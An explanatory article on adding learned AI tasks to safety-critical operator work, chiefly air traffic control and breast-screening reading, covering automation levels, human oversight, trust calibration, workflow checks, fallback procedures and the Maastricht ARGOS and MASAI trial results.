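# AI working beside human operators in safety-critical work: adding learned tasks step by step

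## Operators, procedures and learned tasks

Air traffic control centres, electricity grid control rooms, railway dispatch offices, process plants and hospitals rely on trained people to monitor a running process and keep it within safe limits. These people are operators, whether their job title is controller, dispatcher or radiologist. These organisations are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to operators' work, or trying it out, one task at a time. A system may predict where an aircraft will be in ten minutes, or mark a suspicious patch on a scan. The operator remains responsible for the process and must decide how far to follow a system whose behaviour nobody specified in advance.

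### What operators do

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) examines how human operators work, in collaboration with two grid operators, two railways and the Portuguese air traffic service. When a power line threatens to overload, a grid engineer looks for a remedy by hand and tests it in a simulation before acting on the network. The engineer can change how lines connect, shift generation, limit consumption or draw on batteries. A railway dispatcher responds to a disruption by changing the speed, path or platform of other trains, knowing that a local fix can cause trouble across the network. Both work with uncertain forecasts and limited time. The paper defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect.

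Much of this work follows written procedures, and many of them exist because something once went wrong. For example, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for American controllers, sets a special distance of four nautical miles for a small aircraft following a Boeing 757 on approach. The rule dates from accidents in the early 1990s in which smaller aircraft crashed after flying into a 757's wake. Controllers who have never heard of the accidents still apply what investigators learned from them. Records of ordinary traffic would hardly reveal the reason for the rule, because a gap that is slightly too short almost never causes harm.

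Operators improvise where no procedure exists. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) summarises a 1985 Swedish analysis of accidents with automated factory machines. A quarter of the accidents happened while the worker was correcting a deviation, most often freeing stuck material. In the four cases that were followed up, the workers made the correction in a hurry to keep production going, and some had to invent their own method. The study is old and four cases are few, but it points to a moment that designers of automation easily overlook, when the machine stops and the operator has to fix the problem.

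Written procedures also never cover the whole job. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers as specialists who plan, study and weigh options, and do much more than follow set protocols. A person or AI system new to the control room could learn every procedure and still not know how to do part of the work.

### En-route air traffic control

En-route control covers aircraft in climb, cruise and descent, outside the area immediately around airports. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists the controller's duties as keeping aircraft apart, sequencing traffic and coordinating handovers. The London Area Control Centre, one of the best-documented settings for AI research in this field, handles airspace from 19,500 to 66,000 feet, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). Controllers give these heights in hundreds of feet, as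 flight levels 195 to 660.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated copy of the London airspace for training and testing AI systems, and also describes how controllers work there. The airspace is divided into 32 sectors. Supervisors merge sectors when traffic is light and split them when it grows, so between 5 and 15 combined sectors are usually open. Each is normally run by one tactical controller, who talks to the pilots, often alongside a planning controller, who arranges with controllers of neighbouring sectors how traffic will enter and leave.

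A clearance instructs a pilot to fly direct to a waypoint, turn to a heading, climb or descend to a level, change speed, or switch to the next controller's frequency. The pilot needs a moment to respond, and two aircraft of the same type will respond differently because weight, wind and airline habits vary. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controllers on both sides need to agree on the level, point and estimated time of transfer. This agreement is called a coordination. Standing rules cover many flights, and controllers negotiate the others case by case.

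Separation is the minimum distance between aircraft. Under the American radar rules, it is 5 nautical miles horizontally for most en-route traffic, 3 miles under listed conditions at lower levels, and 10 miles at or above flight level 600. Aircraft closer than that must be 1,000 feet apart vertically up to flight level 410, under the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*, and 2,000 feet apart above that level. A controller who has not coordinated with the next sector must generally keep aircraft two and a half miles inside the boundary. If the neighbouring controller does the same, their aircraft are still five miles apart, even though neither controller knows the other's plans.

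An air traffic controller can have little time to decide. If two aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same level, 53 miles apart and each at 480 knots, they close at 16 miles a minute and will be 5 miles apart in three minutes. If giving the instruction and getting a response takes half a minute, and one aircraft then takes a minute to climb 1,000 feet, the controller has to decide within the next minute and a half. A careful controller would have acted well before that, and much of the skill lies in arranging traffic so that this situation never arises.

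### What makes a learned task different

The FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Both an autopilot and a neural network fit that definition. Engineers write the behaviour of conventional automation as rules and equations, while a system learns how to do a learned task from data, demonstrations or practice.

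Both kinds of method can predict an aircraft's descent, so their results can be compared. BADA, a model maintained by the European agency EUROCONTROL, combines energy equations with set parameters for each aircraft type. Pepper and colleagues kept the equations but replaced the terms for speed, thrust and drag with a statistical model fitted to past flights. They then compared the two on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent fell from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute, and in airspeed from 23 to 17 knots. Descents depend heavily on local airspace procedures and airline habits, which affect flight records but aren't included in an aircraft's reference data. The test covers one common type in one week, and the developers ran it themselves, but the gain is large and has a plausible explanation.

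This closeness to the data is also a weakness, because a correction fitted to last year's flights may mislead if an airline changes how its crews descend. An engineer also cannot find the fault by reading the model, as they could find a wrong number in a table, because the fitted values do not correspond one-to-one to statements about aircraft.

Errors of this kind are hard to foresee. Pepper and colleagues describe one way they arise. Developers often train AI systems in simulators where a given aircraft always flies exactly the same profile. Many machine-learning methods then learn those exact trajectories and generalise poorly when real aircraft climb a little slower or respond a little later. A system trained this way could leave just enough room between two aircraft in every practice run but too little in live traffic, and the problem would not show up in its simulator scores. Pepper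 and colleagues therefore generate varied trajectories, including improbable but plausible ones. This reduces that particular risk, but the training data may still have other gaps.

Conventional software can also behave unexpectedly. Charles Billings, who wrote on cockpit automation for NASA, observed in 1997 that growing complexity makes it harder to verify that software will behave as intended across an aircraft's whole operating range (quoted by Gawron). The difference between conventional software and a learned model is therefore partly one of degree, and it is greatest when someone changes the system. An engineer who corrects a written rule for turboprops can look up which other rules depend on it. Retraining a model adjusts numbers that all its cases share, so improving how it handles turboprops can also change its proposals for jets, in every sector that runs the model, as soon as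 it is updated.

Pepper and colleagues report that aviation authorities have published high-level principles for machine learning in air traffic management, but no detailed standards. They add that the field's existing standards still focus on deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input.

### Functions and levels of automation

"Automating conflict resolution" could mean drawing a coloured line on a screen or having a machine steer aircraft. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) introduced the terms the field usually uses to distinguish such cases in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted a basis for deciding what to automate and how far because, they argued, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

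Their model first splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In a control centre, a tracking system gathers information by merging data from several radars into one picture, and a trajectory predictor analyses it. Deciding could mean choosing which of two aircraft should climb, and acting would then mean sending the clearance. A centre can automate these functions to very different degrees. In London, software already merges the radar data, but controllers still choose the clearance.

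The second part is a ten-level scale for deciding and acting. The left and middle columns below follow the scale as Gawron reproduces it. The right-hand column applies it to a conflict, where two aircraft are on course to lose separation.

| Level | What the computer does | In a conflict between two aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller finds and solves the conflict |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every workable turn and level |
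| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one climb |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | The climb goes out when the controller accepts it |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The climb goes out after 20 seconds unless the controller cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The controller sees the climb once it has gone out |
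| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | The controller has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform | Only some of the climbs appear on the screen |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | The controller has no part in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for daily work. At level 5 (consent), the system acts only after the operator approves, while at level 6 (veto), it acts unless the operator stops it. If the system proposes a climb while the controller is busy with something else, the aircraft will climb at level 6 but not at level 5.

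Gawron notes that, in practice, some aircraft operators recognise only three levels rather than ten: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and letting the flight management computer fly for hours. A level also specifies only what happens if the operator does nothing, not how much the operator can see or how many other jobs need attention during those 20 seconds. Two centres could therefore both run a system at level 6 and give their controllers very different chances of catching a mistake.

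### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and regulators often shorten all this to "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop takes part in each decision, as under consent. A human on the loop watches and could intervene, but the system can run without intervention. The railways in Mussi and colleagues' study are exploring both arrangements. In one, the system detects a disruption, picks a new schedule and puts it into effect, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, the dispatcher and the system look for solutions together, and each can check what the other proposes.

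In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system seem safe when the human changes nothing. They trace the loop to early diagrams of remote-controlled machines, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and a human supervises the circuit. A person inside a control loop gives instructions that alter what happens next. In everyday speech, though, keeping somebody in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. A company can therefore use the phrase for someone who is only kept informed and let the public assume that this person influences what the system does.

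The law can create an incentive to keep the human's role ambiguous. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so giving a person a nominal role may be enough to stop those rights from applying. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that the losses occurred in decision tasks.

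*Humanwashing* is a short polemic that reports no experiment. It mainly criticises systems that pass judgement on people or cases, and argues that these have no real loop. Air traffic control does have a loop, in which radar shows the aircraft, the controller issues a clearance, the aircraft turns, and radar shows the turn. The objection still applies there in a narrower form. In the head-on example above, a controller who first sees the system's plan after the last time to decide can cancel it, but has no time left to replace it with a better one. That controller is on the loop by any definition but has no influence on the outcome. Attention is a further limit. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do, and people in such jobs are poor at watching for rare faults.

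Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. These questions are more specific than the phrase, so an organisation can answer them for a particular task.

### Scope and authority, trust and reliance

A system's scope is the set of cases or conditions in which it may perform a task. Its authority is what it may do within that scope without the operator's agreement.

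Suppose a centre introduces a system that manages descents towards one airport. Its scope is jets on two named routes with no thunderstorms nearby. Its authority is to issue speed changes to those flights by itself, and level changes only with the controller's approval. It passes any other flight, such as a turboprop or a jet near a storm, to the controller, which is called deferral. The centre can extend the system in two ways. Adding turboprops widens its scope, and the system may make new mistakes with them, though the controller still approves each level change. Letting it issue level changes to the jets by itself raises its authority, so the mistakes it already makes can reach an aircraft before anyone has checked them. The ten-level scale covers only authority, so a rating such as "level 6 for descents" doesn't specify which descents the system handles.

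Trust is an operator's belief that the system will do a task well in a given situation. Reliance is the operator's observable behaviour in accepting, checking or overriding the system's output. A controller in a crowded sector may think the system predicts turboprops poorly but accept its proposals for them because she has no time to work out her own. A colleague on a quiet night shift may think the system is excellent but check every proposal because the procedure requires it. Researchers measure trust and reliance separately because a log of accepted proposals would give the wrong impression of both controllers' trust. Neither measure shows whether the trust is justified. That depends on trust calibration, the match between an operator's trust and the system's actual performance. The night-shift controller's trust, for example, may be justified for jets but far too high for turboprops.

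## Fitting the system into a procedure that already works

If software starts accepting handovers between sectors, controllers in neighbouring sectors no longer discuss those flights with each other and may know less about the traffic heading towards them. Designers can anticipate side effects like this only if they know how people do the work now.

### Finding out what the workflow does

The usual starting point is a task analysis. An analyst breaks the job into steps and records what triggers each one, what information the operator uses, what the operator decides and who receives the result. Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) analysed the air traffic controller's working position in detail and sorted its tasks into categories (*The Automation Evolves*, 2022). The analysis was groundwork for a concept that an air traffic service could introduce gradually,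 in which one controller runs a sector with software support.

A procedure manual gives the analyst a first list of steps, but people rarely work exactly as the manual describes. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules shape work only as far as employees adopt them in everyday practice. Groups also develop conventions, habits that members expect of each other because the habits solve a shared problem. An analyst who reads only the manual will miss these conventions, so someone has to watch the work and ask about it.

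Watching also helps establish which errors each step catches. Some steps are meant as checks, while others catch errors as a side effect, and people may not think of those as checks until they are removed.

| Step today | Error it can catch | Change that removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers work one sector | One of them overlooks a conflict | One controller works alone with support tools |
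| Controllers agree on a transfer between sectors | The transfer doesn't suit the receiving controller's plan | Software accepts any transfer it finds free of conflicts |
| Two radiologists read each scan | The first reader misses a tumour | Software sends most scans to one reader |
| A plant operator inspects a machine after a warning | The warning is false | The system books a repair as soon as it issues the warning |

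The first row has a precedent in the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen in southern Germany. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) name the high workload of a controller working alone as one cause. Removing a check can still be the right choice, because checks take time and some catch very little. But designers should know they are removing a check and test whatever replaces it.

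### How controllers live with imperfect tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, made this kind of observation in British air traffic control, using ethnography, the study of how people behave in their normal surroundings. They observed two operations rooms and trainees' simulator sessions, and held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic service NATS and two research partners are developing AI agents to control aircraft.

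Controllers already have software that warns them when two aircraft may lose separation. One controller described wanting to climb an aircraft and getting a screen full of potential conflicts, of which at least half "were never conflicts". This controller said the skill was in learning to weed out the spurious ones. Another said a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time, and was wary in the remaining situations after being caught out in them before. Both figures are impressions, and Procter and Rouncefield don't identify the tools, so the figures can't be compared.

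Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a sense of the tool's "trust contours", the regions where a controller can trust it more or less. They conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise where it is unreliable. That seems right for a tool whose weaknesses are stable and appear often enough for controllers to learn them, but it is less reassuring for a learned system, whose errors may follow no pattern a controller could notice.

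Controllers learn many of their working habits from colleagues on the same watch, the group of staff who share a shift pattern. They swap tips about levels and shortcuts, and different watches use the same equipment in different ways. An analyst who visits only one watch may therefore design for habits that other watches don't have.

Spurious alerts also matter for design, because controllers have to filter them out, even if no flow chart shows that step. Suppose a new system proposes a solution to every alert. If half the alerts are false, half its proposals solve nothing, and for each one the controller has to reject a proposal as well as ignore an alert. If the system could act alone, it would turn aircraft for no reason. Controllers try to issue as few instructions as they safely can, to limit their own workload and the pilots', so they would probably consider these turns bad controlling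 even if no one was ever endangered.

### When help adds work

Tools that work well individually can still overload an operator when combined. DLR's researchers wanted one controller to do the work of the usual pair and supplied six tools to make up for the missing colleague. These drew attention to particular aircraft, automatically accepted conflict-free transfers, ordered departing flights on a timeline, shaded parts of the map, turned information into sound and proposed new routes. Hunger and colleagues tested the set with controllers in a real-time simulation at 80% of the sector's declared capacity and report no negative effect on workload.

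Böhm, Meier and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same simulation in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*. In their summary, the large number of new tools added to the workload. The disagreement is odd because Julian Böhm co-wrote both papers.

Some of it may depend on how researchers measure workload. In *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025), 12 controllers worked simulated traffic both alone and in pairs. They did not rate their workload significantly differently in the two setups. But when prompted for a rating during the run, they took significantly longer to answer if they were working alone. They may have had less attention to spare without feeling busier.

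The experiment varied the number of controllers and the amount of traffic but not the number of tools, so it can't show how much work the tools caused. The claim that they added work is plausible, since each one gives the controller something more to look at, interpret or dismiss, but there is little evidence for it. An easy precaution is to test new tools together, at the traffic levels where controllers would need them, even if each has already passed a test by itself.

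### Where the system's messages appear

DLR's next step was a digital controller that handles some flights itself and refers problems to the human. The two have to coordinate within one sector. To compare ways of doing this, Böhm and colleagues presented three designs to ten air traffic management experts at a workshop, who considered how each would work for redirecting an aircraft, resolving a conflict and handling an emergency.

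The first design used flight strips, narrow panels that each show one aircraft's details as text. Colours marked the flights under digital control and those affected by a problem, and the controller could accept or decline the planned action beside each strip. The second used a separate display showing a copy of the radar picture, the proposed solution and a short explanation. In the third, the human and digital controllers talked to each other, with the separate display as a backup.

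The researchers dropped the audio design after the workshop because the sounds would disturb the concentration of controllers, who already spend much of their time listening to pilots. However, a single tone to attract attention was welcome.

Four controllers and six experts then tried prototypes of the other two designs. Each participant looked at a still image of traffic on the main display, heard a tone and dealt with a request from the digital controller on the side display. They then looked back at the main image and tried to spot what had changed. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

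| Measure | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop rating (0–10) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Prototype rating (0–10) | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Gaze changes between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Average processing time | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Changes spotted, all scenarios | 67% | 63% |
| Changes spotted, redirection | 56% | 38% |
| Changes spotted, conflict | 100% | 88% |
| Changes spotted, emergency | 44% | 63% |

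People preferred the separate display and looked back and forth less than half as often with it. Böhm and colleagues take the steadier gaze as a sign of better understanding. It could also mean that people watched the copied radar picture and neglected the real one. They were, if anything, slightly worse at spotting what had changed on the main display.

The numbers aren't enough to settle this. The detection rates match fractions of eight and nine, which suggests that only eight or nine results were counted in each scenario. If so, one person's answer would change a rate by 11 to 13 percentage points. The traffic was a still image, so participants didn't have to manage other aircraft while reading the side display. Böhm and colleagues call their results general tendencies.

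The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. Participants wanted the new functions inside the main radar display, where they already look. If that is impossible, Böhm and colleagues advise a nearby display that resembles the existing ones and shows the situation as a picture. This fits the ethnography, since a controller skilled at judging alerts on one screen can keep using that skill if new messages appear beside the aircraft they concern.

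### A randomised test of a changed procedure

Swedish researchers have tested a changed procedure on a far larger scale, with real patients, in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). The trial compared the usual way of reading breast scans with a new one at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked and reports how many cancers it found.

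Under the old procedure, two radiologists read every examination. They either find nothing suspicious or decide to recall the woman for further tests. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again and decide together.

In the new procedure, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they switched them on at the end of their reading, so they had to form a view of the image first. The procedure kept the consensus meeting, and radiologists still made the final decision.

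The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists read the scans for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to determine which group's they would read. The table combines the 2025 results with the two-year follow-up results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026).

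| Result | Double reading | AI-sorted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Recalls | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Recalls without cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

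Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better in screening, because some of the extra tumours might never have harmed the women who had them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early tumours that are most likely to be harmless, but about half of the additional early tumours were intermediate-grade, for which the benefit of detection is less certain.

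A count of detected cancers also doesn't include those that both the software and a single reader missed. These appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval-cancer rate, which most directly reflects the effect of removing the second reader. About 92% of the women in the AI group had no second reader.

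The trial tested whether the new procedure raised the rate of interval cancers by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the new rate divided by the old one had to stay below 1.20 even at the upper end of its confidence interval. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new procedure narrowly passed. Because the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, it supports the claim that the new procedure is not much worse but doesn't establish that it is better. Separately, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was higher under the new procedure, and that difference was statistically significant.

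The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have brought back about 400 more women for tests and raised the number of recalls by more than a third.

The evidence covers one brand of scanner, one version of one company's software and a country with low recall rates. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening scans. The trial tested the scores, marks and sorting together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gain. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would be slower to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. A clinic that used the same software but hid the scores, or showed the marks from the start, would be following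 a different procedure.

Other trials have fitted AI into screening differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, that kept both radiologists and added the software as an independent third reader. Any examination the software scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement keeps every existing check but doesn't reduce the radiologists' reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates an average effect across MASAI and two other trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

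### Who starts the work

In MASAI, every woman's examination goes to a radiologist whatever the score. In plant maintenance, work often begins only when somebody notices a problem, so designers must also decide who can start the work. Herrmann describes two designs, drawing on interviews at a German car manufacturer and on a pump manufacturer's customer service.

In one design, the AI system starts the workflow when it detects an unusual pattern in the sensor data. It then proposes a remedy, finds a time slot, assigns staff and orders parts. A supervisor approves each move to the next step. In the other design, a suspicion can come from either the sensors or the plant operator. Someone then questions the system's finding and inspects the machine. The team then starts the repair, only prepares it, or rejects it. The operator and the system can each propose a solution. If a proposal is mistaken,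 there is a separate decision about whether to change the system.

The choice depends largely on how many warnings are real. People who favoured the AI-led workflow assumed that nearly all would be. Early testing at the car plant produced many false warnings, and each one sent an operator to look at a machine. Operators coped by collecting warnings and dealing with the most urgent first.

Suppose a plant gets 40 warnings a month and half are false. The AI-led workflow will prepare 20 unnecessary repairs unless the supervisor stops them, and a supervisor who watches many machines from a distance may have little information to judge them by. The shared workflow requires 40 inspections but catches most of the false warnings before anyone orders a part. If 38 of the 40 warnings were real, the inspections would seem wasteful because they could catch only two false ones.

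The designs also differ when the system misses a fault. An operator who hears a bearing grind can start the shared workflow, but the AI-led workflow has no step that uses this observation. This seems the stronger argument for the shared design, because it holds even if false warnings become rare. Herrmann also prefers the shared design, mainly because it gives workers more autonomy and uses what they know. But he reports options that people discussed in a handful of interviews, and has no figures on breakdowns or costs under either design.

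### Keeping the old procedure usable

Whichever design a workplace chooses, the system will sometimes be unavailable. In MASAI, software failure left 342 examinations without an AI analysis, and radiologists double-read these as usual. This was easy because the same radiologists were already double-reading scans for the other half of the trial, so they were in practice and the clinics had enough of them.

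A clinic that adopts AI-sorted reading for everyone loses both advantages over time. If it cuts its reading staff to match the lower workload and the software then fails, it needs nearly 80% more readings than it has planned for. It can postpone some readings, since a screening scan can usually wait a few days. It could also have radiologists double-read a random sample of low-score scans every week, which would keep the procedure in use and show what single reading misses. Operators also lose skills they seldom use.

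DLR's concept builds on a familiar procedure that lets one controller run both roles in a sector when traffic is light. Hunger and colleagues want to extend this to busy periods with the help of the tools. If the tools fail at 80% of capacity, the centre can't postpone the traffic, and one controller can no longer safely handle both roles. The centre therefore needs a second controller within reach or a way to reduce traffic quickly. The simulation covered only normal conditions, and Hunger and colleagues recommend testing abnormal ones next. Those tests matter most for judging the fallback, and they should include the minutes in which a controller who has relied on the tools takes the work back.

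Responsibility for each step also has to stay clear. At the car plant, managers considered allowing only a few selected employees to adjust the warnings, partly because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to save work. Operators replied that these employees would be too far from the machines to judge. Either arrangement could work, but the plant has to decide who may change a threshold and who must be told. Herrmann adds that when an operator overrides an alarm, the service team needs to be able to understand why.

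In air traffic control, it can become unclear within seconds who is responsible for an aircraft. Participants in DLR's interface study liked a simple division of work in which the digital controller handles all aircraft above flight level 365, but they thought a hard boundary would get in the way during an emergency. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure at flight level 380 and descends at 6,000 feet a minute crosses that boundary after 15 seconds. The procedure has to state who instructs the pilot before, during and after the crossing, and who moves the traffic below out of the way.

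## Choosing which work the system takes first

Before a workplace starts using a learned system, it has to decide how to divide the work between the system and its operators. In air traffic control, for example, a controller and a machine could divide traffic at a certain flight level. A workplace can give the system a small part of the work on every case, or all of the work on a few cases. Both approaches may eventually lead to the same arrangement, but they give operators very different jobs during the transition.

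### Path A and Path B

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles air traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* (2023), Peter Hendrickx set out the centre's plans as a choice between two paths through three stages. In the first stage, people decide with the help of tools. In the second, the machine makes most decisions and people monitor it. In the third, the machine runs by itself and a few engineers look after it.

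Path A keeps the scope wide, covering all kinds of traffic, and raises the system's authority by giving it more and more functions. Hendrickx argues that this makes the monitoring stage inevitable. Path B gives the system high authority from the start, with full automation in a constrained environment, and then widens the scope by expanding that environment. Maastricht chose Path B because it avoids the monitoring stage.

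*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025), a TU Delft doctoral thesis based on work with Maastricht controllers, draws a comparison with self-driving cars, using Tesla and Waymo as examples. Tesla keeps adding functions to cars that people drive anywhere, while Waymo runs driverless taxis only in certain urban areas.

De Rooij's main objection to Path A is that the controller must check the system's proposals. To approve a proposed climb, the controller must study the surrounding traffic to see whether the climb is safe, which can take as long as finding a solution unaided. De Rooij compares this to on-the-job training, where an experienced controller sits beside a trainee and watches every action. As the system improves, the controller finds fewer errors and is left with a monitoring job that people do badly.

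Path A lets a centre begin with easy functions, such as transferring a flight to the next sector, and lets controllers get used to them one at a time. Path B needs a system that can do the entire job for the flights it takes, including the parts hardest to automate. Hendrickx's comparison is also slightly unfair to Path A, because his definition of the monitoring stage includes developing the system without enough attention to operators' needs. Path A may inevitably lead to monitoring, but the system can still be designed with enough attention to those needs.

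Europe's official plan for air traffic management mostly follows Path A, but it has moved slightly towards Path B. De Rooij notes that the plan's 2025 edition renamed the fourth automation level from "high" to "confined" automation, in which the system makes all decisions within a predefined scope. The target date for reaching that level is 2045.

### ARGOS, the Maastricht system

Maastricht's version of Path B is the ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System (ARGOS). It divides flights into basic and non-basic. A basic flight, such as one that crosses the area high up without changing level, needs little attention. A non-basic flight may climb or descend several times and come close to several others. The plan is for ARGOS to control basic flights entirely and to support controllers with the rest.

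Hendrickx says ARGOS must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The growing margin makes sense because predictions get worse with time. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 64 miles in eight minutes, so the 3 extra miles allow for one aircraft being out of place by just under 5% of the distance flown. ARGOS should also try to send each flight directly to its exit point, let it climb early and descend late, keep it inside the sector, and produce stable solutions. A plan that changed every few seconds would be hard for a controller to follow and could mean repeated instructions to the pilot.

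Some of this is ordinary programming, but the learned part that Hendrickx describes predicts how fast aircraft will climb, descend and fly, using inputs such as the type, operator, airports and temperature. Errors in such a model would matter most for flights that change level, and ARGOS would mostly leave those to people at first. Starting with basic flights therefore also keeps the system away from its weakest predictions.

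The system could also start with night traffic, which EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives as an example of when it might carry out its own solutions. Everyone can tell whether a limit based on the time of day applies, whereas two people may disagree about whether a flight is basic. But thunderstorms and medical emergencies can still happen on a quiet night, so the centre would need further conditions for ending automatic control.

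ARGOS would run in one of three modes, according to de Rooij:

| Mode | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight | Approves, rejects or asks for a revision |
| 2 | Controls the flights allocated to it | Controls the others and can take flights back |
| 3 | Controls every flight and raises an alert outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors on request or takes flights back |

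Only the second mode follows Path B. The first is very close to Path A, because Maastricht plans to introduce it gradually to test the system and let controllers gain confidence in it. The third leaves the controller with nothing to control until an alert arrives, which is the situation Path B was supposed to avoid. Path B may therefore delay and shorten the monitoring stage without removing it.

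In May 2025, de Rooij described ARGOS as still in development, with two elements already on controllers' screens. Since 2020, the menus for choosing a flight level have used colour to mark levels that other traffic occupies. Since 2024, a display has shown which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both are decision aids that controllers can use with any flight, and neither controls an aircraft. Automatic control of basic flights was still a plan, so the evidence for it comes from simulators.

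### What six controllers chose to delegate

In the first experiment, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024, *Flight-Based Control Allocation*) studied whether controllers would share a sector with a machine and which flights they would give it. The participants were six Maastricht controllers with an average of almost 15 years' experience. They used SectorX, a simulator built at TU Delft to look like the Maastricht display. Each spent 90 minutes controlling traffic recorded on a February day in 2020, in two sectors combined into one. The scenario contained 104 flights, with 15 to 30 present at any time.

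As each flight approached, the colour of its label suggested who should take it, green for the controller and blue for the machine. The controllers didn't know what the suggestions were based on, and each saw suggestions from a different scheme. They could ignore the colour, and could hand over or take back a flight at any time.

| Controller | Flights suggested for the machine | Flight time actually delegated |
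|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the Jever sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the Delta sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

The controller who saw no suggestions to delegate handed over slightly more than the one who saw suggestions to delegate everything. Only controller 3 made a real effort to follow the scheme, after noticing that the machine was running one whole sector. This controller also said that a single manual flight among automated ones was hard to handle.

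The others departed from the suggestions largely because the schemes left out factors that mattered to them. Afterwards, they ranked the traffic immediately around a flight high among their reasons, and none of the schemes took it into account. A level flight can be difficult if three others are about to cross its path, and a long climb can be easy in empty airspace. The type of flight also mattered. One controller kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo aircraft throughout because it was close to airspace that Maastricht doesn't control.

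The other main reason was that the machine could change a flight's level but couldn't turn it or send it directly to a later point on its route. Controllers often took a flight, gave it a direct route, and passed it to the machine once its path was clear. They were in charge for only 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the instructions. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same experiment that controllers also sometimes took over a flight just before it was due to descend, because the machine didn't show when it would start the descent.

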